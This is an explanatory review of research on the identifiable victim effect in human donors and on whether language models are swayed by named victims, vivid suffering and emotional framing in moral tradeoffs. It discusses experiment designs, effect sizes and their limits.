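# Are language models swayed by affective framing when making moral tradeoffs?

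## What is affective framing, and what does it do to people's moral choices?

Affective framing means presenting a case in a way that arouses feeling without changing the facts that bear on the decision. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) tested this with two letters asking for donations to the charity Save the Children. People on a Pennsylvania campus who had just earned $5 for filling in a survey each received one of the letters. One had a photograph of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl from Mali who was at risk of starvation. The other gave figures: food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi, and more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed immediate food aid. Everyone read that donations would go towards the same food crisis. Those who saw Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who saw the figures gave $1.17.

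A donor or a language model is swayed by a framing if the framing changes their answer while the relevant facts stay the same. This definition leaves open whether favouring an identified person can be justified. Whether models are swayed now matters in practice because people ask them to recommend who gets help, judge conduct and advise users in distress.

### How an assistant model is made

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it to do this on a very large body of human writing. The resulting base model has no settled role and continues whatever text it receives, so given a charity letter, it may just write more of it.

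In instruction tuning, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on requests paired with good replies. They often also train it on people's choices between two answers to the same request, which makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. A company that deploys the assistant can put standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of anything the user types. For example, the company might tell the model to act as a grant evaluator for a foundation. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. A user can ask for it, and developers train some models to do it routinely.

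An experimenter can vary each of these stages. An experimenter can also show one model both versions of an appeal thousands of times, and the model won't remember one version when it answers the other. Nobody can do that with a person, so psychologists compare groups of people instead.

### From statistical lives to Rokia

The economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinction behind the Rokia experiment in a 1968 essay on the value of preventing a death. He wrote that the death of a particular person invokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe ...", and that most of this disappears when the death is statistical. Statistical victims are people in need described only by numbers or as a group. People tend to give more to a specific, described person than to unnamed people in equal need, which is now called the identifiable victim effect. The usual example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell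 down a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent her family more than $700,000, which could have saved many other children if it had gone to preventive health care.

The effect of identifying a person in need is hard to test because a name or photograph also conveys age, sex and perhaps nationality, and donors may respond to those. The letter about Rokia had another flaw as a test, because it promised that the money would go to her. A donor could think that the money would rescue one child, which is a different outcome from giving millions of people a little relief.

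In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) had already avoided both problems. They gave students $10 each, then made half of them, chosen by lot, hand it back. Each student who kept the money could share it with a student who had lost theirs, identified only by a number. Some drew that number just before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just after. Neither group learned anything else about the recipient. Students who drew the number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, while those who drew it after gave $2.12.

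Cohen's d puts gaps like this one on a common scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of the answers (their standard deviation). Here the gap is $1.30 and the spread within the groups is about $2.19, so d is roughly 0.6. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.6 means that a random member of the higher group gives a higher answer than a random member of the lower group about two times in three. At 0.2, which researchers by convention call small, that falls to about 56%, and at zero it is 50%. When the subjects are models, d can be large even if the gap is small, because a model's answers may hardly vary. A model that nearly always answers $4 to one letter and $5 to the other has an enormous d for a gap of one dollar.

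The two researchers then tested the idea at airports and shopping centres around Pittsburgh, using a real appeal to fund a house for a needy family. Donors gave $2.93 on average when they read that the charity had already chosen the family from a list, and $2.33 when they read that it would choose one later, a d of about 0.26. The effect therefore also appeared outside the laboratory, but at less than half the size.

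In their studies with Rokia, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic also tried to reduce people's tendency to react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. In the first study, half of the 121 participants read a short lesson explaining this tendency before the appeal, with Jessica McClure as the example. In another study, with 165 people, some participants first did arithmetic problems and others first answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby".

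| What donors did before the appeal | Average gift, Rokia | Average gift, statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Read the lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Did arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |
| Answered questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |

The lesson made donors consistent by halving what they gave to Rokia, while gifts prompted by statistics stayed the same. Arithmetic had much the same effect. That experiment had no group without a task, so it cannot show whether doing sums lowered the gifts or answering questions about feelings raised them. But in a further study of 159 people, with no such tasks, the average gift for Rokia was $2.38, almost exactly the figure after the questions about feelings, which suggests that the sums lowered the gifts. In the same study, printing the famine statistics alongside Rokia's story lowered the average to $1.43.

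Small and colleagues also checked whether donors had taken the lesson as a hint. For half of a new group, they reworded it to say that people give "less" to statistical victims instead of "more" to individuals, and the wording made no detectable difference. Since nobody knows the correct sum to give a hungry stranger, they consider the bias to be inconsistency, rather than giving too much to one victim or too little to the others.

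### One victim, eight victims, millions

In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) next tested whether identification works for groups. They told 247 students in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight. In both stories, a new drug could save the child or all eight children if someone raised 1.5 million shekels soon. Some students read only that the child or children were ill. Others also got ages, ages and names, or ages, names and photographs.

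The full set of details raised the average pledge for a single child from 47 shekels to 84, but pledges for the eight children barely changed, at 44 shekels without details and 43 with them. This is the singularity effect, in which identifying victims raises giving mainly when there is only one. Students who saw photographs pledged nearly twice as much to save one child as to save eight, even though the one child was always a member of the eight. Seeing the child's face seems to have caused the increase, since age alone did not raise pledges and the rise with age and name was too uncertain to establish an effect.

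In a second study, Kogut and Ritov asked 112 students how they felt. On a seven-point scale, students rated their distress ("worried, upset and sad") at 4.0 for the unidentified child, 5.3 for the identified child, and 4.4 for the group, whether or not it was identified. Ratings of sympathy and compassion hardly differed between conditions. Distress weakly predicted the size of the pledge, with a correlation of 0.30, but sympathy did not. Kogut and Ritov suggest that students may have rated their sympathy as high in every condition because decent people are supposed to feel it. A third study repeated the comparison with real money, and students gave 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for eight.

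A related pattern, psychophysical numbing, is the weakening of concern for each person as the number of people at risk grows. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues) gives the standard example, a choice between saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 and saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues reported in 1997 that people prefer to save the 4,500 out of 11,000, although the number of lives saved is the same. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert and colleagues, 2015) describes a way of valuing lives in which each life saved counts for less than the one before, and the proportion saved matters more than the number.

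Concern may start to fade well before the number of people in need reaches the thousands. In 2014, Västfjäll and colleagues found that people's warm feelings towards children in need declined as the number of children rose from one to two to eight, as measured by self-reports and activity in the muscle used to smile. They called this compassion fade.

Numbing, a rival explanation of the identifiable victim effect, can account for at most part of it. Rescuing a girl in a well solves the whole problem because she is the only victim, while the same money spent on a famine helps only a small share of the victims. But the effect also appeared in studies without this difference in proportion. In Jerusalem, the treatment would reach either all eight children or none. In Pittsburgh, every donor read about one family from the same list, and gifts were still larger when the charity had already chosen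 the family.

### How firm the human effect is

Most of these experiments were small, and later research, reviewed in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024), offers much weaker support for the effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results and found an average correlation of only .05 between identifying victims and helping them (a d of about 0.10). The correlation was .10 (a d of about 0.20) when the appeal identified one victim, and there was no reliable gain when it identified a group. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), which reports the same tests on language models, uses 0.10 as the human d for a single victim. That number is actually the correlation, so the benchmark should be about 0.20.

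Even this modest average may be too high. The three largest studies in the pool found effects close to zero, including a correlation of .004 in one with 12,802 participants. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed the same studies, correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results more readily than null ones, and estimated a correlation of .002. They also repeated the Rokia experiment with a large sample, hypothetical donations and an analysis plan fixed in advance, and found no identifiable victim effect.

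Majumder and colleagues repeated the second Jerusalem study with 2,003 Americans recruited online and kept 1,835 for the analysis. They used the same photographs, slightly distorted, and gave the children common American names. Identifying a single child made no difference to what people said they would give or to how distressed they felt, so neither part of the original finding replicated.

Participants in the replication imagined donating from a $5 payment, while the original question had no upper limit. Many chose the full $5, which left little room for one story to draw larger donations than another. The use of hypothetical money is less likely to explain the failure to replicate, because the original Jerusalem study used it too. The effect might still be different when people donate real money, as they did in the Rokia experiments, to a child shown in a vivid photograph. But current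 evidence suggests that identifying a victim has little or no effect on how much the average donor gives, and that the early studies overstated the effect.

The finding that people are indifferent to number has held up better. The Americans offered about as much for one child as for eight, roughly $3, which is odd if lives count equally. But they offered less, and reported less distress, when the children had Russian names and a stated Russian nationality than when the children were American (d about 0.2 on both).

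Studies disagree partly because experimenters put the question differently. In Kogut and Ritov's other 2005 paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims*, one identified child drew larger donations than a group when different people judged the two appeals, but the preference reversed when the same person had to choose between them. Erlandsson (2021) extended this comparison in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, which reports ten studies with 9,187 participants. Two of the studies concerned identified patients, one involving children with cancer and the other set in the COVID-19 pandemic. Some participants rated a single medical project, while others saw two side by side and either rated both or had to pick one.

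When a different group of people rated each project, three identified patients scored higher than three unnamed ones, by 8 points out of 100 in the cancer study and 10 in the pandemic study. The share of a budget that people set aside did not differ reliably. When forced to choose, 73% of people in the cancer study and 65% in the pandemic study picked the identified patients. Both options helped three patients, so this preference did not mean helping fewer people.

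Identifying a patient has less influence when people compare projects side by side. When people judged each project alone, they rated one for a single identified patient about as highly as one for three unnamed patients, in effect overlooking two lives. When they saw both, most chose the three unnamed patients, and only 13% in each study chose the single identified patient. Erlandsson explains this by how easy each feature is to judge and to defend. People can't tell whether three patients is many without something to compare it with, but they respond to a name and a face immediately. Seeing both projects makes the number easy to judge, and few people think a name should outweigh two lives.

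The proportion of people saved affected judgments far more than identity did. When each project was judged alone, one that could treat 6 out of 6 patients scored 79, and one that could treat 6 out of 100 scored 44. This effect occurs even without a photograph, and it may be the most dependable effect in human judgment related to affective framing.

### Two theories of why feeling enters the decision

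Psychologists have two main explanations for these results. The first, dual-process theory, divides thought into a fast, automatic mode driven by feeling and a slow, deliberate one that calculates. A specific, vivid person engages the fast mode, while a table of figures engages the slow one. Deliberation should therefore weaken the pull of a named victim but have little effect on responses to statistical victims, who aroused no feeling to begin with. The arithmetic experiment tested this prediction, and its results matched.

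According to the theory of affect as information, which goes back to Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, people who must judge something hard to measure, such as what a stranger's rescue is worth, use their feelings about it as evidence. They give those feelings more weight when they seem relevant to the judgment. This is consistent with the results of the first Rokia study. Donors in all four groups reported similar levels of feeling, so the lesson had not made them measurably less sad. But the correlation between feeling and giving was .55 among those who saw Rokia without the lesson and between .33 and .39 in the other groups. Donors who had read the lesson may have felt as much for her but trusted the feeling less.

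Neither theory implies that thinking always makes people less generous. Small and colleagues cite an experiment on subsidies for AIDS patients, in which politically liberal participants helped patients they blamed for their illness as readily as other patients, but only when they had enough attention to spare to think it over. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) tested a philosophical argument based on Peter Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. The argument raised donations, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of a well-tested appeal with a picture of one child in need.

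## Do models give more to a named victim than to many unnamed ones?

On average, models give slightly more to the named victim, but some do the reverse and others give everyone the maximum. The most direct evidence comes from Raiyan, who adapted the human experiments for 16 language models from nine organisations in March and April 2026. The ten experiments yielded 51,955 usable answers. Raiyan told each model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole-dollar amount from it. The donations were hypothetical, so the models gave up nothing by being generous. Later studies have tested newer models, but only on related questions.

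### The Rokia appeal, put to 16 models

Experiment 1 reused the text of the two Save the Children letters, without the photograph. In some prompts, Raiyan replaced Rokia with another child, such as Moussa, a nine-year-old boy from Niger. Raiyan also varied the wording of the famine statistics. Each prompt asked how much the model would give, how much a typical person should give, or how much the model would advise someone else to give.

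Models gave $4.06 on average to the named child and $3.79 in response to the statistics. The standard deviations were $1.28 and $1.16, or about $1.22 pooled, so the $0.27 gap is a Cohen's d of about 0.22 (Raiyan reports 0.223). This is close to the corrected human figure of about 0.20 for a single victim, though Raiyan calls it twice the human effect.

The models differed from one another far more than this average suggests. "Instruct" marks a version with instruction tuning, and "base" one without it.

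| Model | Average gift, named child | Average gift, statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | $4.29 | $3.40 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA 3 70B base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
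| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | no spread |
| LLaMA 3 8B Instruct | $5.00 | $5.00 | no spread |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| LLaMA 3 8B base | $1.40 | $3.00 | −0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

The $5 limit distorts the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct always gave the maximum, so we can't tell whether they would have favoured anyone. Without these two, the overall d rises to 0.265. LLaMA 3 70B Instruct, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Granite 3.3 8B also gave every named child $5, and might have given more without the limit, which would have widened the gap in dollars. But the limit also reduces the spread of the answers, which inflates d.

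For Claude Opus 4.6, a d of −0.30 corresponds to giving five cents less to named children. The model gave $3 in response to the statistics. The published figures are consistent with 65 answers about named children, of which 62 were also $3 and three were $2.

By the usual significance tests, eight models gave more to the named child, two (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2) gave less, and six showed no clear difference. The six include LLaMA 3 8B base because it often failed to answer in the required format. But these tests rely on the answers being independent, which is doubtful here. Raiyan asked each question repeatedly at two temperatures, 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 0 it nearly always picks the most likely word, and at 0.7 it often picks others. For each of the 13 models with a full set of answers, the averages at both temperatures are exact multiples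 of 20 cents. Averages of 50 independent answers would rarely all be so round. The most likely explanation is that each model received five prompts of each kind and gave the same amount whenever a prompt was repeated. In that case, a model's result rests on five prompts of each kind, however often Raiyan repeated them.

For two models, changing the temperature reversed the result. GPT-5.2 gave the named child more than the unnamed victims at temperature 0 ($4.20 against $3.80) but less at 0.7 ($3.00 against $4.00). GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave the named child less at temperature 0 ($3.80 against $4.20) but more at 0.7 ($5.00 against $2.80). Kimi K2.5 has the largest effect size (d) in the table, but it contributed only 35 answers, and its gap at temperature 0 was 17 cents.

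The overall average is also uncertain. The results by model cover only about half of the experiment's answers (1,823 of 3,726). Across all the answers, the named child received $3.62 and the unnamed victims $3.32 at temperature 0, compared with $3.52 and $3.40 at temperature 0.7. The combined gap is about 17 cents, with a d of roughly 0.13. As a group, the models therefore favor the named child only weakly, and a model's place in the table is a poor guide to how it would treat new appeals.

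### When the named child is also in more danger

In Experiment 10, the preference for a named child was several times larger. Raiyan compared a named child with regional statistics for Appalachia (United States), Moldova, and Mali with its neighbours. Across 5,989 answers, the effect size (d) was 1.26 for the American child, 1.14 for the Moldovan and 0.99 for the Malian. Models gave $4.08 to Emily, a seven-year-old from Appalachia, and $2.88 in response to the statistics about children there. For Mali, the figures were $3.80 and $2.80.

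However, the texts in each pair describe different situations. Emily is in a county hospital with a severe illness, weighs 35 pounds, and could die unless someone helps pay for her care. According to the matching statistics, more than 500,000 children in the region lack adequate healthcare, and about 50,000 have serious, treatable illnesses that their families can't afford to address. The statistical text doesn't mention anyone being in hospital or at risk of death. The prompt also invited the model to help with "the medical treatment described below", although the statistical text describes no treatment. A donor could therefore have good reason to choose Emily even if her being named made no difference to them.

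The appeals in Experiment 1 have a milder form of the same problem. Rokia's letter includes a promise that the gift will change her life for the better and that Save the Children will provide food, education, medical care and lessons in hygiene. The famine statistics come with no promise about what the money will achieve.

Experiment 8 matched the facts better. All of its texts concerned children at a medical centre whose lives were in danger from severe malnutrition and treatable illness. Some texts gave no further detail about the children, while others added their age, their age and name, or a full story with details such as Rokia's two small braids and her walks to the village well. For a single child, the full story raised the average gift from $3.33 to $3.59 (d = 0.25). The story also gives the child's weight, 28 pounds, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of identifying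 the child. But with the danger and the treatment held roughly constant, identifying the child added about 26 cents, around a quarter of the gap in Experiment 10.

The name itself doesn't seem to increase donations. Experiment 9, with 6,148 answers, built up the description of one victim in six steps. Stating that the victim was seven years old raised the average gift by 38 cents, the largest increase of any step. Adding that she was a girl named Rokia from Bamako, Mali, lowered the average to $3.27, the lowest in the series. The full story then raised it to $3.62.

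Models may give more when they learn how young the victim is, and more again when they learn how ill she is. This would explain the two increases more simply than Raiyan's suggestion that a list of attributes makes a child look like a data point until a story makes her seem like a person again. A careful donor might think both her age and her illness relevant. In the Jerusalem study, however, age alone had not raised pledges.

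Raiyan designed Experiment 10 to test whether models favour victims close to home, on the assumption that their mostly English training text makes the United States "near". Emily, the American child, received 28 cents more than Rokia, the Malian child, while gifts prompted by statistics differed by only eight cents between the two regions. Most of the gap between the children came from GPT-OSS-20B, which gave Emily $4.53 and Rokia $2.76. The instruction-tuned LLaMA 3 models gave $5 to each child.

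Nearness doesn't generally predict which lives a model favours. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used models' choices between outcomes to estimate how they trade off lives in different countries. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States much less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which came from a different model and a different kind of question, but neither result supports a general rule that models favour Americans.

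### Do larger numbers count for more?

Models gave less as the number of victims grew. In Experiment 7, with 2,492 answers, Raiyan described severely hungry children in Mali who might starve, in numbers ranging from one child to three million. Models gave $3.29 on average for one child and $2.38 for three million (d of about 1.0), a drop of about 14 cents for each tenfold increase in the number of victims. Adding a comparison to the prompt, such as that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium, raised gifts for the largest groups but did not remove the decline.

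The share of variation in answers explained by the number of victims also differed by model. It was 33% for LLaMA 3 70B, zero for Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3 235B, and 6% for all the models together.

Raiyan interprets the decline as psychophysical numbing. But the single victim was "a child named Amara, aged 6", and the larger groups had no names, so going from one victim to ten removed the name as well as increasing the number. Some of the decline may therefore be another identifiable victim effect.

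Giving the same amount to every group would not have been irrational either. Five dollars buys about as much food whether ten children are hungry or three million, and so helps about as many of them. A donor who wants to do the most good may therefore have no reason to give more when the crisis is larger. This argument can justify equal gifts, but it doesn't explain why models gave less to larger groups, since a bigger famine doesn't by itself make food more expensive.

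The comparison of one child with eight in Experiment 8 has a similar weakness, because Raiyan's texts omit the cost of treatment. With full stories, models gave $3.60 for one child and $3.59 for eight, a difference well within chance. In the Jerusalem study, where the same sum would save either one child or all eight, equal giving would have shown indifference to seven lives. But if treating eight children costs eight times as much as treating one, a $5 gift does equal good in both cases, and equal giving is correct.

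In Experiment 8, the models did not reproduce the singularity effect, because identifying the victims raised gifts for groups too. Full stories raised gifts by 46 cents for the group of eight children, from $3.13 to $3.59, and by 26 cents for the single child. Without any details, models gave 20 cents less for the group than for one child, and identifying the group closed that gap.

A fairer test of whether models neglect numbers would vary how many people are saved. *Utility Engineering* does this by fitting a score to a model's preferences over outcomes such as saving N lives. The score follows a logarithmic curve, a constant plus a multiple of ln N, so going from 1 life to 10 adds as much as going from 100,000 to a million. More lives always score higher, so a model that follows the curve will save the larger group when both options are certain. The flattening matters when there is risk.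 Taken at face value, the curve makes a coin toss between saving 1 person and saving 10,000 as good as saving 100 for certain, although the coin toss saves about 5,000 on average. However, the researchers chose the logarithmic curve before fitting it, so its use is weaker evidence of numbing than a comparison of several curves would be.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports that models prefer larger numbers when they compare outcomes. For Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, saving 1,000 people of a given religion ranked near the top and saving one person near the bottom. On another list, saving 60 humans scored 2.91, saving two humans 2.27 and saving one cockroach −2.16, so the extra 58 human lives added only 0.64. The paper also finds a gap between such preferences and behaviour, so a high score does not guarantee that a model would work harder to save more people.

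*Does Chat-GPT display ‘Scope Insensitivity’?*, an early, informal test, found a similar pattern in a business setting. When a company's problem grew, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended spending more on it, but not proportionally more.

Some of this flatness may come from asking about one case at a time. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted a curve in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the amount raised to some power. A power of 1 means doubling the money doubles the strength of the rating, and a power near 0 means the amount barely matters.

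When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated each amount in a separate prompt, their ratings were roughly proportional to the amount raised to a power of between about 0.16 and 0.20. At a power of 0.2, sixty times the money makes the rating only about 2.3 times as strong. When one prompt contained all the amounts, the powers rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so the ratings grew almost in proportion to the money. When the context included a model's own earlier ratings, the powers fell between these two ranges.

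Marks and Vollberg also had models choose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and the two models above took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it paid more on average, so they were sensitive to money when they had to choose, despite their flat ratings. This experiment involved no victims, but it suggests caution about Experiment 7, in which models saw one number at a time. Erlandsson found that people also respond more to numbers when they see two projects side by side. But most models still favoured a named child in a direct comparison, when Raiyan had them split $5 between Rokia and a general fund.

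### Answering "as a person would"

In Experiments 2 to 10, Raiyan gave every model the role of a participant in a behavioural economics study and told it to answer "naturally and honestly as a person would". A model that follows this instruction may predict what a person would do. If it has learned from its training text that people give more to a named child, it should do the same in this role, even if it would advise a charity differently. Experiment 1 also included prompts with no role and prompts that made the model an adviser, but Raiyan pools the results from all three kinds of prompt.

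The assigned role can change giving much more than Rokia's name does. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) used the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to share with another. With the rest of the wording fixed, the average share given was 49.1% when the prompt described a generous decision-maker and 22.1% when it described a selfish one. People playing the same game give about 28% on average.

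*Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) found that giving models human-like identities in the dictator game did not reliably make them behave like people. How closely they matched people depended on the model and the wording of the prompt, with no clear pattern. Raiyan's later experiments are therefore a poor guide both to what people would give and to what an assistant would recommend in its ordinary role.

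Models follow some human habits of giving without being told to imitate anyone. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, to divide $10,000 among two, four or five people who needed help with medical costs, rent or education. The prompts gave the models no role to play. Lukk wrote the requests by hand, using 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns as a guide, and varied the reason for each person's hardship. In one version of a request, a tenant lost a job after months of weak sales. In others, the tenant quit hoping to find something better, or lost the job after missing shifts because of drinking.

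People whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people whose own choice had led to it, who in turn received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. Mentioning a step towards recovery, such as 30 days without a drink, raised the amount for the stigmatised group by $795. Surveys in Western countries find a similar ranking of who deserves help. The largest models tended to follow this ranking most closely, with an average effect size (d) of 1.30 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 0.46 for the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

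Lukk's benchmark does not test the identifiable victim effect, because every applicant has a name and the stories change facts that many people consider relevant. But it does show that models can reproduce human patterns of giving when simply asked for an allocation. Role-play may have inflated Raiyan's results, but models could prefer named victims without it.

### Do models recognise the experiment?

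Models may also recognize the experiment from their training text. The Rokia study is one of the best-known experiments on charitable giving, and the training text of current models very likely includes accounts of it and its result. When Raiyan asked models directly about the identifiable victim effect, 94.5% of answers defined it correctly.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, used other textbook effects to measure how much naming an experiment changes a model's responses. In one test, five scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the model replied. GPT-OSS-120B, which Raiyan also tested, never went along with them when the prompt presented this as a routine task. When the prompt named Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, the model conformed 83.3% of the time, sometimes stating the correct answer before giving the group's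 wrong one.

Bose found the same pattern in a test closer to affective framing, in which the model chose between a safe and a risky response to a disease outbreak. People tend to prefer the safe option when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the risky one when the same outcomes are described as lives lost. This change of wording shifted GPT-OSS-120B's choices by two percentage points in the routine version and by 62 points when the prompt named the effect.

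Naming an experiment did not always produce the expected result. Two Llama models did not follow a majority that gave the wrong answer, even when the prompt named the experiment, and GPT-OSS-120B never showed the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what has already been spent on it. Raiyan's prompts fall between Bose's two conditions because most mentioned a study in behavioural economics, but they generally did not name the effect it was testing.

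Familiar wording can matter as well as a familiar name. In another of Bose's tests, the prompt named the conformity experiment and gave Llama 3.3 70B an agreeable personality. The model conformed in 46.2% of cases with the textbook lines, but in only 3.8% when Bose replaced them with invented strings of symbols. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found a related problem in moral judgments. Four older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, matched people's ratings of 30 published scenarios. But small wording changes that altered the scenarios' meaning shifted people's ratings much more than the models'. For example, people rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two as equally moral.

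A model's reaction to the original letter about Rokia may therefore be a poor guide to its reaction to a new appeal. But two of Raiyan's results suggest that models aren't only responding to a famous study they recognise. Emily from Appalachia appears in no famous study, yet models favoured her over statistics by a wider margin than they favoured Rokia. And in Experiment 9, models gave less as the description came to include Rokia's name and home town, which we would not expect if her name prompted them to reproduce the known result.

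Recognition could also work in the opposite direction, if a model spots the bias and corrects for it. Raiyan's Experiment 3, which collected 5,685 answers, made the bias easier to spot by describing it in a passage before each appeal. Two versions of the passage were neutral, one emphasising strong reactions to individuals and the other weak reactions to statistics. The third said that people "irrationally" give more to identifiable victims, and told the model to be consistent and rational. The effect size (d) was 0.35 and 0.30 with the two neutral passages and 0.27 with the third, differences small enough to be due to chance. The explicit instruction raised giving overall but left most of the gap between identifiable and statistical victims in place.

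A model that can define the effect may also fail to notice it in ordinary writing. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), trained annotators read 50 news articles and marked passages that could trigger any of nine biases in a reader. Seven of the articles contained passages that exploited the identifiable victim effect. Six leading models were nearly as good as people at telling which biases an article might trigger, but much worse at finding the passages responsible. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best model scored 0.22 for locating the passages, while the two annotators agreed with each other at 0.50. These scores cover all nine biases, so they don't show how well models detect the identifiable victim effect.

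Models do seem to correct for unequal treatment by race or gender when they can see it. Lukk gave them sets of requests that were identical except for names suggesting different races or genders. The typical model divided the money equally every time, though Grok 4.20 did so in only 32 to 38% of the sets that varied race. Lukk then disguised the comparison by also giving each applicant a different story. Equal splits became rare, as one would expect when needs differ, but the average gap between white applicants and others also rose, from $36 to $121.

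Models may have recognised the obvious version as a test of bias, or it may have resembled examples from their training. They may also have been right to treat identical requests equally, although that principle should still apply when the comparison is harder to spot. When the only difference was the reason for someone's hardship, the typical model split the money equally in just 3% of cases, however obvious the comparison. Lukk suggests that developers have trained models to avoid particular biases, such as those of race and gender, but have not trained them to ignore the story behind a request.

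## Do vivid suffering and expressed feelings change what models judge to be wrong?

Vivid suffering and expressed feelings do change models' moral judgments, but the size of the effect depends on the model and on whose feelings the prompt describes. Most models become somewhat more willing to break a moral rule when the prompt dwells on suffering that breaking it would relieve. Some small models also rate the same act as better or worse depending on the mood of the person doing it, but mood affects the ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash much less.

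Vivid suffering, expressed feelings, and the mere mention that someone was wronged are easy to confuse, but they give a judge different information. A hostage's screams may indicate how much harm a rescue would prevent. Remorse may show how a person regards what they did. If a classmate breaks a student's tablet, we learn nothing about the student's character. A model could reasonably respond to the screams and ignore the broken tablet, so each manipulation needs its own test.

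### Vivid suffering and broken rules

In November 2025, researchers tested 22 models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on a set of dilemmas called Contextual MoralChoice. Each dilemma offers two actions, exactly one of which breaks a common moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive". In one dilemma, a gang is holding hostages at an unknown location, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The emotional version adds a recording of the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help". Another version adds that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, and another makes the hostages the decision-maker's family.

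The researchers wrote emotional versions of 138 dilemmas. The suffering always belongs to people whom breaking the rule would help, so a model that responds to it should become more willing to break the rule. The researchers measured this with the contextual preference shift (CPS). For a dilemma x and an added detail v, it is

CPS = P(rule-breaking option | x with v) − P(rule-breaking option | x).

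Each probability is estimated from 60 answers, ten for each combination of three question wordings and two option orders. Suppose a model breaks the rule in 12 of 60 answers without the added detail and in 18 of 60 with it. The probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30, a shift of 0.10, or 10 percentage points. This isn't a reversal, because the model still usually follows the rule. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 is equally large but reverses the model's preference.

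Each kind of added detail shifted every model's average answer towards breaking the rule, and most of these shifts were between 5 and 15 points. On the 108 dilemmas that had all three extra versions, the average model moved by about 6 points with vivid suffering, 10 with a benefit of breaking the rule, and 5 with a personal tie. Reasoning before answering made little difference. The shift from emotional detail was 3.7 points without reasoning and 3.1 with it for GPT-5.1, and 6.8 and 6.3 for Qwen3 8B.

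The effect of vivid suffering also varied with the rule at stake. It moved models by 4.7 points on average when the alternative was to kill, 7.3 when it was to break the law and 9.0 when it was to deprive someone of freedom.

Answers to some individual dilemmas shifted much more than these averages. One dilemma asks whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm. When the researchers added "sleepless nights and anxiety", some GPT-4-series and Claude models went from never banning the user to always doing so. In a dilemma about assisted death, emphasising the patient's agony changed people's answers but not those of most models, perhaps because safety training fixes their answers on that subject. Models' answers also barely changed when a dilemma contained an explicit order, such as a command to soldiers to stand down while civilians were at risk.

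### How people responded to the same dilemmas

The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, most of them young Europeans. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma. Vivid suffering raised the share who chose to break the rule from about 57% to 67%, an average shift of 10.5 percentage points.

| Added detail | Average shift, models (108 dilemmas) | Average shift, people (20 dilemmas) |
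|---|---|---|
| A benefit of breaking the rule | 10 points | 8 points |
| Vivid suffering | 6 points | 11 points |
| A personal tie to the person in need | 5 points | 12 points |

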